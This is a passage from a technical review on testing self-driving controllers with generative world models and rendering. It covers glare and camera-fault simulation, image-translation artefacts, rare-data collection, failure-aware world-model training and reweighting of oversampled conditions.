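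Lighting doesn't explain the whole advantage. The researchers' generators still did better on the grey braking images and the taxiing images when they scored both kinds of generator at the centre of their latent ranges. On taxiing, one of the researchers' generators, with 50,000 parameters, scored 0.867 for structural similarity, slightly above the small copy's 0.849, even though the copy had an advantage. Cai and colleagues did not publish the GANs' training images for braking, so differences between those images and the new ones could account for some of the gap there.

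These averages don't measure coverage, since poor images of a rare condition would barely lower them. The test frames also came from the same simulated town and range of sun heights as the training frames, so they contain no conditions that were absent from the training data.

With this generator, the verifier proved 4,677 of the 10,000 braking cells safe. After 550 GPU-hours it had left 1,825 cells undecided, nearly all because it had not yet analysed them. The proof covers every sun altitude in the range but not rain or camera faults. Every training frame came from a simulator.

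The researchers also replaced the perception network that Cai and colleagues released, because it uses attention, for which verifiers compute loose bounds. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original type and size. The larger attention-based network's distance estimates were off by 0.17 metres on average, and the replacement's by 0.38 metres. So a proof may be available only for the less accurate controller.

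The method could cover some camera faults without any training images. One extra layer after the generator can model a dead column by multiplying that column by a number between 0 and 1. Another can model lens dirt by blending in a fixed picture at variable strength. Both layers multiply bounded quantities, which the verifier already handles for FiLM. Akinwande and colleagues don't try this, and each added layer would loosen the bounds somewhat.

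### Can broad pretraining fill the gaps?

Some developers hope that a model trained on a vast range of videos can generate conditions that their own cameras never recorded. Waymo (2026), a driverless taxi operator, makes this claim for its Waymo World Model. The company took Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce the data that its cars' cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) would record. Engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the scene or, with a text prompt, the time of day and weather.

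Waymo says this allows it to explore situations its fleet never observed, such as a tornado, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The announcement shows these as video clips but reports no measurement of how closely they match real recordings, how often a requested condition appears at full strength, or whether the driving system behaves the same way in simulated and real versions of a condition.

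The claim is plausible for things that many people have filmed. A model that has seen thousands of snowy streets could probably put snow on a bridge. Glare is harder because part of it arises in the lens and sensor, and the pretraining videos come from phones and dashcams. Only the company's own recordings show how glare looks through the cameras on its cars. Broad training also doesn't guarantee realistic events, since Yang and colleagues found a bias towards success in general video models as well as in robot models.

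Waymo could test the claim by withholding a condition it has recorded. For example, its engineers could remove every snowy drive from the later training stage, have the model generate snowy drives, and compare the driving system's behaviour on the generated and withheld drives. Similar behaviour would support the claim for snow, but would be weaker support for tornadoes, for which there may be no recordings to compare.

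In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used pretrained diffusion models to change the conditions in images from a simple driving simulator to dust storm, night, autumn and so on. The simulator still calculated the car's motion. They tested four lane-keeping networks in nine conditions with three editing methods, 108 runs in all, and found 600 failures, about 20 times as many as with the simulator's own conditions.

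The published counts, added up by method, make that total less impressive:

| Editing method | Images that an automatic check rejected | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing (changes the whole image) | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting (repaints everything except the road) | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement (then lightly reworks the whole image) | 12% | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from the method that most often spoiled the road and whose images people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that such images may mislead the controllers. The method also changed the images most, so some of these failures may reveal real weaknesses in the controllers, but we can't tell from the study which ones.

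The safer methods have the opposite problem. Inpainting keeps the road exactly as the simulator drew it, so the road and its markings stay clear even in a dust storm. The automatic check may also make conditions milder. It rejects an edited image if the road area found by a segmentation network differs too much from the area found before editing. If dust hid half the road, the network would probably find less road and the check would discard the image. A check for this purpose would need to compare the edited image with the simulator's record of where the road is, and allow the road to be invisible.

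Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because these conditions affect tyre grip as well as the image. If a generator changes only the image, the simulated car still brakes as if the road were dry, so the test can't show it sliding on a wet road.

### Calculating what a bad lens does

A renderer doesn't need examples of a condition if engineers know the physics. For glare, it works out the angle between the camera and the sun, estimates how much stray light reaches each pixel, and calculates the recorded brightness as

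recorded = min(1, e(L + S))

where *L* is the light from the scene, *S* is the stray light and *e* is the exposure. With *e* = 1 and *S* = 0.7, the road at 0.3 and the marking at 0.6 both come out at 1, as before. If the camera reacts by halving its exposure, they come out at 0.5 and 0.65 and the marking is visible again. A renderer with the right sun but the wrong exposure control could therefore hide a failure or invent one.

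Many tests skip this calculation and edit finished images instead. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, analysed how each part of a vehicle's camera can fail and published software that imitates the effects. The table lists four of these faults and what image editing loses for each.

| Fault | How the software imitates it | What this leaves out |
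|---|---|---|
| Lens flare | Adds a flare at a random position and angle | Where the sun is |
| Dirt on the lens | Lays one of 36 pictures of dirt over the image | Sunlight scattering off the dirt |
| Wrong exposure | Multiplies the brightness by a factor from 0 to 15 | Detail that the sensor had already lost |
| Dead pixels | Sets chosen pixels to black | The camera's own processing, which mixes neighbouring pixels |

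The order matters for exposure, for example. Suppose the sky has brightness 2 and a white lorry in front of it has brightness 1.5. A sensor with a maximum of 1 records both as 1. At half the exposure, it would record 1 and 0.75, and the lorry would stand out. Halving the brightness of the finished image instead gives 0.5 for both, so the lorry stays invisible. A renderer can avoid this by keeping the original light values and applying each fault at the point in the camera where it happens.

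The edited images still show which faults deserve attention. Ceccarelli and Secci applied the faults to photographs and ran six car-detection networks on the results. Flare had a large effect on the four networks that use one camera, lowering one network's detection score from 89 to 57 out of 100. Dirt made little difference on average, and dead pixels lowered the worst-affected score only from 88 to 84.

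They then put 17 faults into a closed loop in CARLA, with 150 runs for each. The driving network had 4 collisions with clean images and 5 with one dead pixel, and it also tolerated a dead column. This may be because its developers had trained it on images with random missing pixels. Blur, strong noise, condensation, a scratched lens and a completely black image degraded its driving the most. The detection networks had tolerated most scratches, so a fault that looks harmless on single photographs may still matter in a closed loop. However, the two tests used different networks, and the closed-loop test used only one picture of a scratched lens.

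The researchers left flare out of the closed-loop test because it depends on the sun's position and the car's movement, and because CARLA already draws its own flare. The study therefore has no closed-loop result for a fault that did some of the worst damage on photographs.

Rain provides better evidence that rendering can match real conditions. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) simulated falling drops, estimated the light in each photograph and calculated how the drops would look. They trained existing networks further on these images and tested them on real recordings from nuScenes. In real rain, object detection improved by 15 per cent and pixel labelling by 35 per cent over the original networks. The rendered rain must therefore share something useful with real rain, but the result doesn't show that a network fails equally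 often in both.

*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) extends the method with learned rain and a combination of the two. The tester sets the amount of rain, so it can serve as a scale of severity. Rendered rain reduced object detection by about 15 per cent but multiplied the error in estimated distances by six. A controller that brakes according to distance could therefore fail while its detector still seems to work well.

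### Adding rendered images to the generator's training

Developers could fill a gap in the generator's training data by adding rendered images of glare. But if every glare image is rendered and every clear one is real, the generator will also learn to associate the label "glare" with smooth textures and simplified trees. A controller tested on the generated images might then fail because of those textures, or handle them easily because it trained on similar renderings.

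Developers can reduce this confusion by also rendering clear scenes and adding a source label, "real" or "rendered", to every image. The tester then requests glare with the label "real", a combination absent from the training data. Generators can sometimes produce new combinations, so this may work, but checking it requires some real glare images.

Adding rendered images also changes how common glare is in the training data. A generator trained on 9,900 real images and 1,000 rendered ones with glare would, unprompted, show glare in about 9 per cent of its images. The tester has to set the frequency by stratified weighting.

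### How a realism filter can remove the glare

Rendered images often look artificial, so some developers pass them through a translator, a generator that makes them more realistic. This helps train perception networks. *NeuralSRender* (2026) converted CARLA scenes into realistic video and trained an object detector on the result. On real photographs the detector scored 40.6, against 35.1 for one trained on the raw renderings.

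Translation can also lose information from the renderings. When the same study guided the translation by depth alone, the detector scored 30.9, worse than with raw renderings. A second network, which labels every pixel, did improve.

Translators can remove the condition that the tester added. They are usually trained with a discriminator that learns to tell translated images from real ones. If glare appears in half the rendered images but only 1 per cent of the real ones, the discriminator can use glare as evidence that an image is translated. A translator that matched the real frequency exactly would have to remove the glare from 98 of every 100 images that have it.

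*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) tested networks that converted one type of MRI scan into another, using synthetic brain scans. Half of the input scans showed a tumour, and the researchers varied the share of tumours among the target scans from 0 to 100 per cent in 11 steps. CycleGAN, a translator that learns from unpaired images, removed tumours when the target scans had none and added them to healthy scans when all the targets had them. In the example images from the networks that used a discriminator, the tumours grew gradually as their share of the training scans rose, which fits the worry that a condition with few examples will come out too mild.

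CycleGAN is meant to prevent such changes by requiring a second network to turn the translated image back into the original. But the translator can encode the information that network needs in faint patterns, so a scan without a visible tumour can still be turned back into one with a tumour. A controller would receive only the scan without the visible tumour.

Image translators that match their target images better may cause larger changes. *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) compares two methods for turning photographs of horses into zebras. Horses filled about 18 per cent of the pixels in their photographs, and zebras about 37 per cent in theirs. CycleGAN kept the animals about the same size, so its zebras filled 19 per cent. The newer method enlarged them to resemble the target photographs, so its zebras filled 31 per cent. If a translator enlarged a car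 in a braking test, the car would look closer than it is.

Developers can train an image translator without a discriminator if they have matching pairs of images. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a small car whose track also exists in a simulator, and trains a translator on 2,559 pairs of simulated and real images of the same view, using only the pixel error. A controller trained on real images strayed 28.0 centimetres from its route on average in the simulator, and 13.1 centimetres once the translator had converted the images. This translator beat two that used discriminators. But a translator can't learn about glare from pairs recorded without it, and in the tumour experiment pixel error also failed when the training scans contained no tumours.

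Another remedy is to train a separate translator for each condition, using target images that all show it. Baresi and colleagues did this with CycleGAN because diffusion models were too slow for a closed loop. Their night translator had only night images as targets, so removing the darkness would have raised its loss. But each network depends entirely on its target images, which in their case came from a diffusion model.

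Developers can keep the translator from removing faults inside the camera by adding them after translation instead of before. They render the scene, translate it into a realistic image, and then add stray light, dirt, exposure errors or dead pixels. This order loses some precision because translated images usually no longer contain light values above the sensor's maximum. The translator can still remove conditions in the scene itself, such as a shadow or a wet road that reflects the sun.

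Translated video can also flicker. *DriveCtrl* (2026) notes that earlier video translators had difficulty keeping frames consistent over time. If a translator removes the glare from every second frame, a controller that fails only after three bad images in a row will pass the test.

A tester can check for erasure by running the controller on each image before and after translation. If the controller misses the lane marking in the rendered glare but finds it after translation, either the translator weakened the glare or the rendering's artificial look caused the failure. Comparing the marking in the two images will often show which.

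### Rendering only the gaps

The tester can also use the two sources separately, the generator for clear runs and the renderer for conditions the generator lacks. The stratified formula then combines the results without the need to train a network on a mixture of the two.

The renderer's flaws then affect the glare result, so the tester needs a control. Suppose the controller never fails in real clear light, but fails in 6 per cent of rendered runs without glare and 26 per cent of the same runs with it. The artificial look of the images probably explains the 6 per cent, leaving about 20 points for glare. Fremont and colleagues used this kind of comparison when they switched the aircraft's shadow on and off. The subtraction is only approximate, because artificial texture and glare together may cause more failures than the sum of what each causes alone.

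Developers can make the renderer's clear runs more realistic by reconstructing a scene from real recordings. *Cam2Sim* (2026) does this with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. In one urban scenario, a camera-based driving network behaved more like it did in real runs when given these images than when given CARLA's ordinary ones.

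Reconstruction works best near the recorded route. *SPVC* (2026) reports that existing simulators often produce severe artefacts when the car moves far from that route, and that inserted objects may not match their background. Waymo makes the same complaint about reconstruction and presents its own world model as the solution. A failing controller tends to leave the recorded route, so the images may get worse just as it fails. The artefacts may then cause a failure themselves, or evaluators may blame them for a crash that began with a real controller error.

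These comparisons with real cameras concern ordinary scenes, and rain is the closest that any of them comes to glare.

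## What data should be collected to fill the gaps?

Testers need real images of glare to check rendered glare against, and a generator usually needs them before it can produce convincing glare. Training the generator on these images lets testers find out whether the controller can handle glare. Teams also collect rare images for a separate purpose, to retrain the controller, which may then learn to handle glare.

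### What 500 images of glare cost

Suppose glare appears in 0.1 per cent of the images from a car's camera, and the developers want 500 images with glare. They would need about 500/0.001 = 500,000 images from random driving. If they drive west on clear evenings instead, and glare appears in 20 per cent of those images, they need only 2,500.

At ten frames a second, that is 14 hours of driving against about 4 minutes. Both are short, but the generator needs images from many drives to learn how glare varies. Four minutes of one evening contain only one road, one height of the sun and one windscreen. If the team keeps five images from each drive with glare, it needs 100 such drives. With glare in 1 per cent of drives, as in the invented example, that takes about 10,000 random drives, or 500 evening drives if a fifth of them have glare.

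Data from clear evenings alone would show glare only with an evening sky and a westbound road. The generator may then never learn to produce glare on an eastbound road in the morning. Recording some winter mornings, and the same westbound roads on overcast evenings, would help to separate the glare from its surroundings.

### Choosing what to add

Coverage scores for each condition show which recorded conditions the generator reproduces badly. The existing recordings may already contain enough examples of these conditions that were sampled too rarely in training, so this is worth checking before collecting more driving data.

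Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26 per cent of the data, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7 per cent. The researchers then continued training but sampled every task equally often instead of every frame. On held-out recordings, the accuracy of the predicted video improved by an average of 0.88 decibels, a logarithmic measure of pixel error. The improvement was only 0.42 decibels when they rebalanced the data for just the part of the model that encodes images, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the full gain.

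Developers can also mine old logs for rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) measured how much this yields at Waymo. Hand-written rules and language models that read images cut 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of those, or roughly 2,100 miles. The resulting dataset is for driving networks, but a team could mine training clips for a generator in the same way.

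The 30 per cent measures how often the automatic stage was right about the scenes it picked, not how many rare scenes it missed. Its rules use labels that Waymo's software produces automatically, such as detected objects and their predicted paths. If glare hides a car from the detector, a rule for finding close encounters with cars may miss that scene, although the lidar on Waymo's vehicles could detect some of the hidden cars. The 11 categories include construction zones, cyclists, cut-ins and debris, but none is for light, weather or camera faults. A team that wants scenes with glare would have to write its own rule, probably based on the sun's position.

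Mining can also find almost no examples of a rare case. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data for clips of trucks hauling large trees, whose branches hide nearly the whole vehicle from behind, and found fewer than five. They fine-tuned their driving generator on an equal mix of rare and ordinary clips, training only a small set of added weights to preserve its general abilities. They generated 500 ten-second clips of such trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips for training an object detector. The detector's recall on 99 labelled examples of the trucks rose from 1.0 to 69.7 per cent, and its score on ordinary objects hardly changed.

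So the generator learned something useful about an object from a handful of clips. But the logs contained so few real clips that the 99 test examples may show only a few trucks, perhaps including some that the generator learned from. The generator also started from a general video model that had probably been trained on many videos of trees and trucks. It would have less prior training to build on when learning a dead pixel column from five images. Cheng and colleagues leave testing a driving controller inside the generator to future work.

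### Recording where models disagree

Teams can also find gaps by comparing predictions. They can train several copies of a model on the same data, or run one generator several times with different random noise, and record more data wherever the predictions differ. Hansen and Wang found that disagreement between random runs had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the accuracy of their model's predictions, so it is a good warning sign. Two other signs that also need no labels did about as well.

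They used one of these to choose new recordings. The model decodes a predicted frame into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the code has moved. A large shift suggests an unfamiliar scene. At each stage, the simulated robot carried out whichever candidate actions gave the largest shift. The researchers collected 50 runs for each of ten new tasks, retrained the model and used it to plan the robot's actions:

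| Who chose the actions in the 50 new runs | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| No new runs | 0.276 |
| Random choice | 0.228 |
| The model's warning sign | 0.325 |
| A trained expert controller | 0.362 |
| A person at a keyboard | 0.362 |

Random recording appears to have done worse than none, but each score averages only three attempts per task, so chance may account for some of the differences. Prediction improved with both kinds of recording. Before the new runs, the model's videos were 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Afterwards they were 2.7 decibels better with random runs and 3.0 better with chosen ones, so most of the gain came from having any recordings of the new tasks.

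Disagreement between models may not flag glare, because models trained on the same clear images may all confidently predict a clear road. The robot's own actions could lead it to other unfamiliar situations, but no steering command produces glare. A fleet could instead compare each camera image with the generator's reconstruction of it and save the worst matches. In one of Hansen and Wang's examples, the model reconstructed an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, the kind of error this check would catch. Their experiments were all simulated, without sensor noise, so the check still has to be tried on real roads.

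### Which data repair a world model?

The most direct evidence comes from CureWM, the method in *World Models Dream of Success*. Its developers kept the architecture and training objective of released robot models and changed only the data. Their main test used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and they made the new recordings as follows:

1. Take a recording in which the robot succeeds.
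2. Alter its actions from a chosen moment onwards, for example by weakening the grip. The developers used Yang and colleagues' six alterations, each at five levels of severity.
3. Replay the altered actions from the same starting state.
4. Label the run by what happened.
5. Add the failures and the successes to the original data and train the model further.

Altering the actions in 27 recordings and replaying them gave 810 different runs, about 70 per cent of which still succeeded. Labelling the altered actions as failures without replaying them would therefore have been wrong most of the time.

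The model assigns each sequence of actions a value that estimates whether the task will succeed. The researchers called a value optimistic if it was above 0.5 for a sequence that failed. On 484 held-out failures, 80 per cent of the values were optimistic after further training on the original data, compared with 30 to 43 per cent in four separately trained CureWM models.

A model could lower that figure by becoming pessimistic about everything, so the researchers also report the success-failure value gap, which is the average value of the successful actions minus that of the failing ones. They compared several kinds of extra data:

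| Data added to the original set | Training steps | Optimism | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,500 | 79.3% | 0.003 |
| 140 fresh failures of the robot's own controller, 580 successful replays | 7,500 | 66.9% | 0.014 |
| 140 failures from altered actions, the same 580 successful replays | 7,500 | 46.9% | 0.124 |
| Old failures from the original set, repeated | 17,500 | 78.3% | 0.004 |
| 242 failures from altered actions, no successful replays | 17,500 | 49.0% | 0.152 |
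| 242 failures from altered actions, 580 successful replays | 17,500 | 30.2% | 0.282 |

The second and third rows have the same number of failures for each task, so quantity doesn't explain the ninefold difference in the gap. Repeating old failures had almost no effect. Fresh failures were also slow to collect, because the controller ran 8,000 times to produce 238 of them, about one in 34, compared with three in ten for the altered actions. More than 60 per cent of the fresh failures came from two of the ten tasks.

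The researchers suggest a reason why altered replays might work better. If each situation in the data appears with only one action, a model can fit all the outcomes while ignoring the action. If the data also includes two runs from the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails, a model that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its best prediction is one half, which gives a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) on each run. A model that uses the action can bring both losses close to zero. However, the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the researchers don't claim that the shared starting point is the whole explanation.

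CureWM also misclassified more successful replays as failures than before, 38 per cent instead of 31. For runs in which the wrist tilted but the task still succeeded, the rate nearly doubled, from 35 to 68 per cent. The gains carried over partly to two other LIBERO suites that had contributed no altered replays, but not to a third, LIBERO-10, where the model still separated success from failure no better than chance. Its optimism on that suite was only 2.5 per cent because it gave low values to nearly every action, including 99 per cent of the successful ones.

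Most of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations that were also in the original training data. The other 53 came from just three unfamiliar demonstrations. A team that collects glare data can avoid this overlap by holding back whole drives for testing, rather than scattered images from drives the generator has trained on.

The main limitation for controller testing is that the value improved much more than the video did. On 231 of the held-out failures, the researchers also checked whether the predicted images looked more like the recorded success or the recorded failure. The share that looked more like the success fell only from 56 to 45 per cent, so a tester who judged a controller by these videos would still miss many failures.

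The video results were better on a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. Across two small tests, predictions for failing actions came closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases with ordinary further training and in 10 of 30 with CureWM. The CureWM model trained on 145 recordings and the other on 31, so the extra data may account for some of the difference. Repairing the model on cups didn't improve its predictions for picking up cubes.

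### Events that nobody can safely record

CureWM needs somewhere to run the failing actions. A robot can drop a cup a hundred times, but braking late behind a real lorry to record a failure is too dangerous. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* argues more generally that researchers can't deliberately collect many safety-critical events at scale without unacceptable risk.

Accident footage is one substitute, and it greatly improved the crash predictions of that study's driving model. However, the researchers discarded about 30 per cent of their 8,815 training videos because they were too short, were of poor quality or lacked annotations. They also had to estimate the path of the car carrying the camera from the video. Errors in that estimate make the link between action and outcome less accurate, and the CureWM results suggest that this accuracy matters. The footage also shows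 only one outcome for each accident, so the model is never trained on what would have happened if the driver had braked earlier.

Staged tests can supply both crossings that end in a collision and crossings that don't. The Wisconsin researchers used their recordings of the dummy crossing in front of the van only to test their model, but a team could collect similar recordings for training and vary when the driver brakes. Hitting a soft dummy at walking pace would provide real collisions. Speed limits what these tests can cover. Braking as hard as the car in the earlier example, a van at 4 metres per second stops in about 1 metre, compared with 57 metres from 30 metres per second. A generator trained only on slow crossings would have to extrapolate to fast ones.

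Camera faults are much easier to collect, as long as the faulty camera doesn't steer the car. Engineers could mount two identical cameras side by side, smear dirt on one lens or turn one camera by a degree, and let a person drive. Every image from the altered camera would show the fault, so 500 examples need only 500 images, though these should again come from varied drives. Each would also have a matching clean image from the same moment, much like CureWM's pairs. Unlike edited images, these would include the effects of sunlight scattering off the dirt and the camera's own processing. Sensors rejected by a manufacturer might work for dead pixels. This is a suggestion rather than a result, but the gap looks like one of the cheapest to close.

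### Failures made by a generator

A generator could perhaps make the failures that are so hard to record. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, did this for a two-armed robot that moves reels of electronic components. They first trained a world model further on 66 real recordings, 29 of which contained failures. Then they spliced the motion from a recorded failure (the donor) into a successful recording (the host). They gave the model the host's first image and the spliced motion, and it generated what happened next. In one example, the robot carried a blue reel safely in the host recording but dropped it on the table in the generated one.

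A real robot once made the motion that caused this failure, and the generator produces the rest, including where the reel lands. It can do so because it trained on real drops. Without them, it might have shown the reel staying in the gripper after the same motion, as in the optimistic videos that Yang and colleagues found. Seo and colleagues tried to make the released Vista model show a crash, but they had no motion from outside the model to rely on, and the search failed.

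Even with a real motion, the intended failure didn't always occur. Santhosh and colleagues generated 108 candidate videos and kept 75 as failure clips, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. Across all their work on this task, they discarded only about 10 per cent of the videos as unsuitable, so many of the other 33 candidates probably showed no clear failure. Some of those may be correct, because a motion that drops a reel in one scene can succeed in another, but we can't tell which from a generated video.

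A failure detector trained with the 75 clips found 33 of 36 failures in a separate real session, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real recordings alone. It raised no false alarms in 41 clean runs, while the other detector raised them in five. This is a small, preliminary test. The detectors differed in their number of training steps and their mix of examples, and the five extra detections could be due to chance.

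Improving the detector does not improve the generator. Adding generated failure clips to the generator's own training data makes failures more common but adds no evidence about how reels fall, and any mistakes in the generated outcomes become part of the next model's data. CureWM avoids this because a simulator or a real robot determines each outcome. Glare data also has to come from a real camera or a physical calculation, not from the same generator.

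### Correcting for oversampling

Teams usually repeat rare clips in training, as Cheng and colleagues did with their half-and-half mixture. The generator can still lose rare conditions in later steps. Cheng and colleagues distilled their generator into a faster one with a reverse-KL objective, which penalises missing conditions only weakly. In 10 per cent of the training steps they added a loss on real video, which they report makes training more stable and reduces mode collapse. If glare makes up 1 per cent of that real video, only about one training example in 1,000 is a real clip of glare, so a team may want to oversample glare there too.

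Oversampling makes the generator's frequencies wrong on purpose. Suppose half the runs from the retrained generator contain glare, and the controller fails in 20 per cent of those, as on the road. Random sampling then gives a failure rate of 10 per cent, 50 times the true 0.2 per cent. The tester can correct this by giving each run a weight:

weight = share of real drives with the condition / share of generated runs with it

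A glare run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a clear run gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Out of 10,000 generated runs, 1,000 fail, all in glare. Their weights add up to 20, so the estimated failure rate is 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent. The tester should count the share of glare in the generated runs instead of assuming that it matches the training mixture. Stratified testing avoids that count, and formal verification needs no correction.

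The weights correct only for conditions that someone has labelled. Collecting glare data by driving straight into the sunset may produce more severe glare than ordinary driving does. In the earlier breakdown, a fifth of real glare runs were severe, and the controller failed in 92 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the mild ones. If half the collected glare is severe and the generator copies that proportion, the estimated failure rate in glare would be 47 per cent and the corrected total 0.47 per cent, more than twice the true rate. A team that avoided the worst glare for its drivers' safety would underestimate the rate. Weighting mild and severe glare separately would fix both errors, provided that the generator can produce both kinds of glare.

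A team has to estimate real frequencies from drives that nobody chose for their glare, so it needs to keep recording some ordinary drives even after it knows where to find the rare ones. If 20 of 2,000 ordinary drives contain glare, the 95 per cent interval for its true share runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. Because of that uncertainty, the estimated failure rate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.31 per cent, even with a perfect generator and unlimited test runs.
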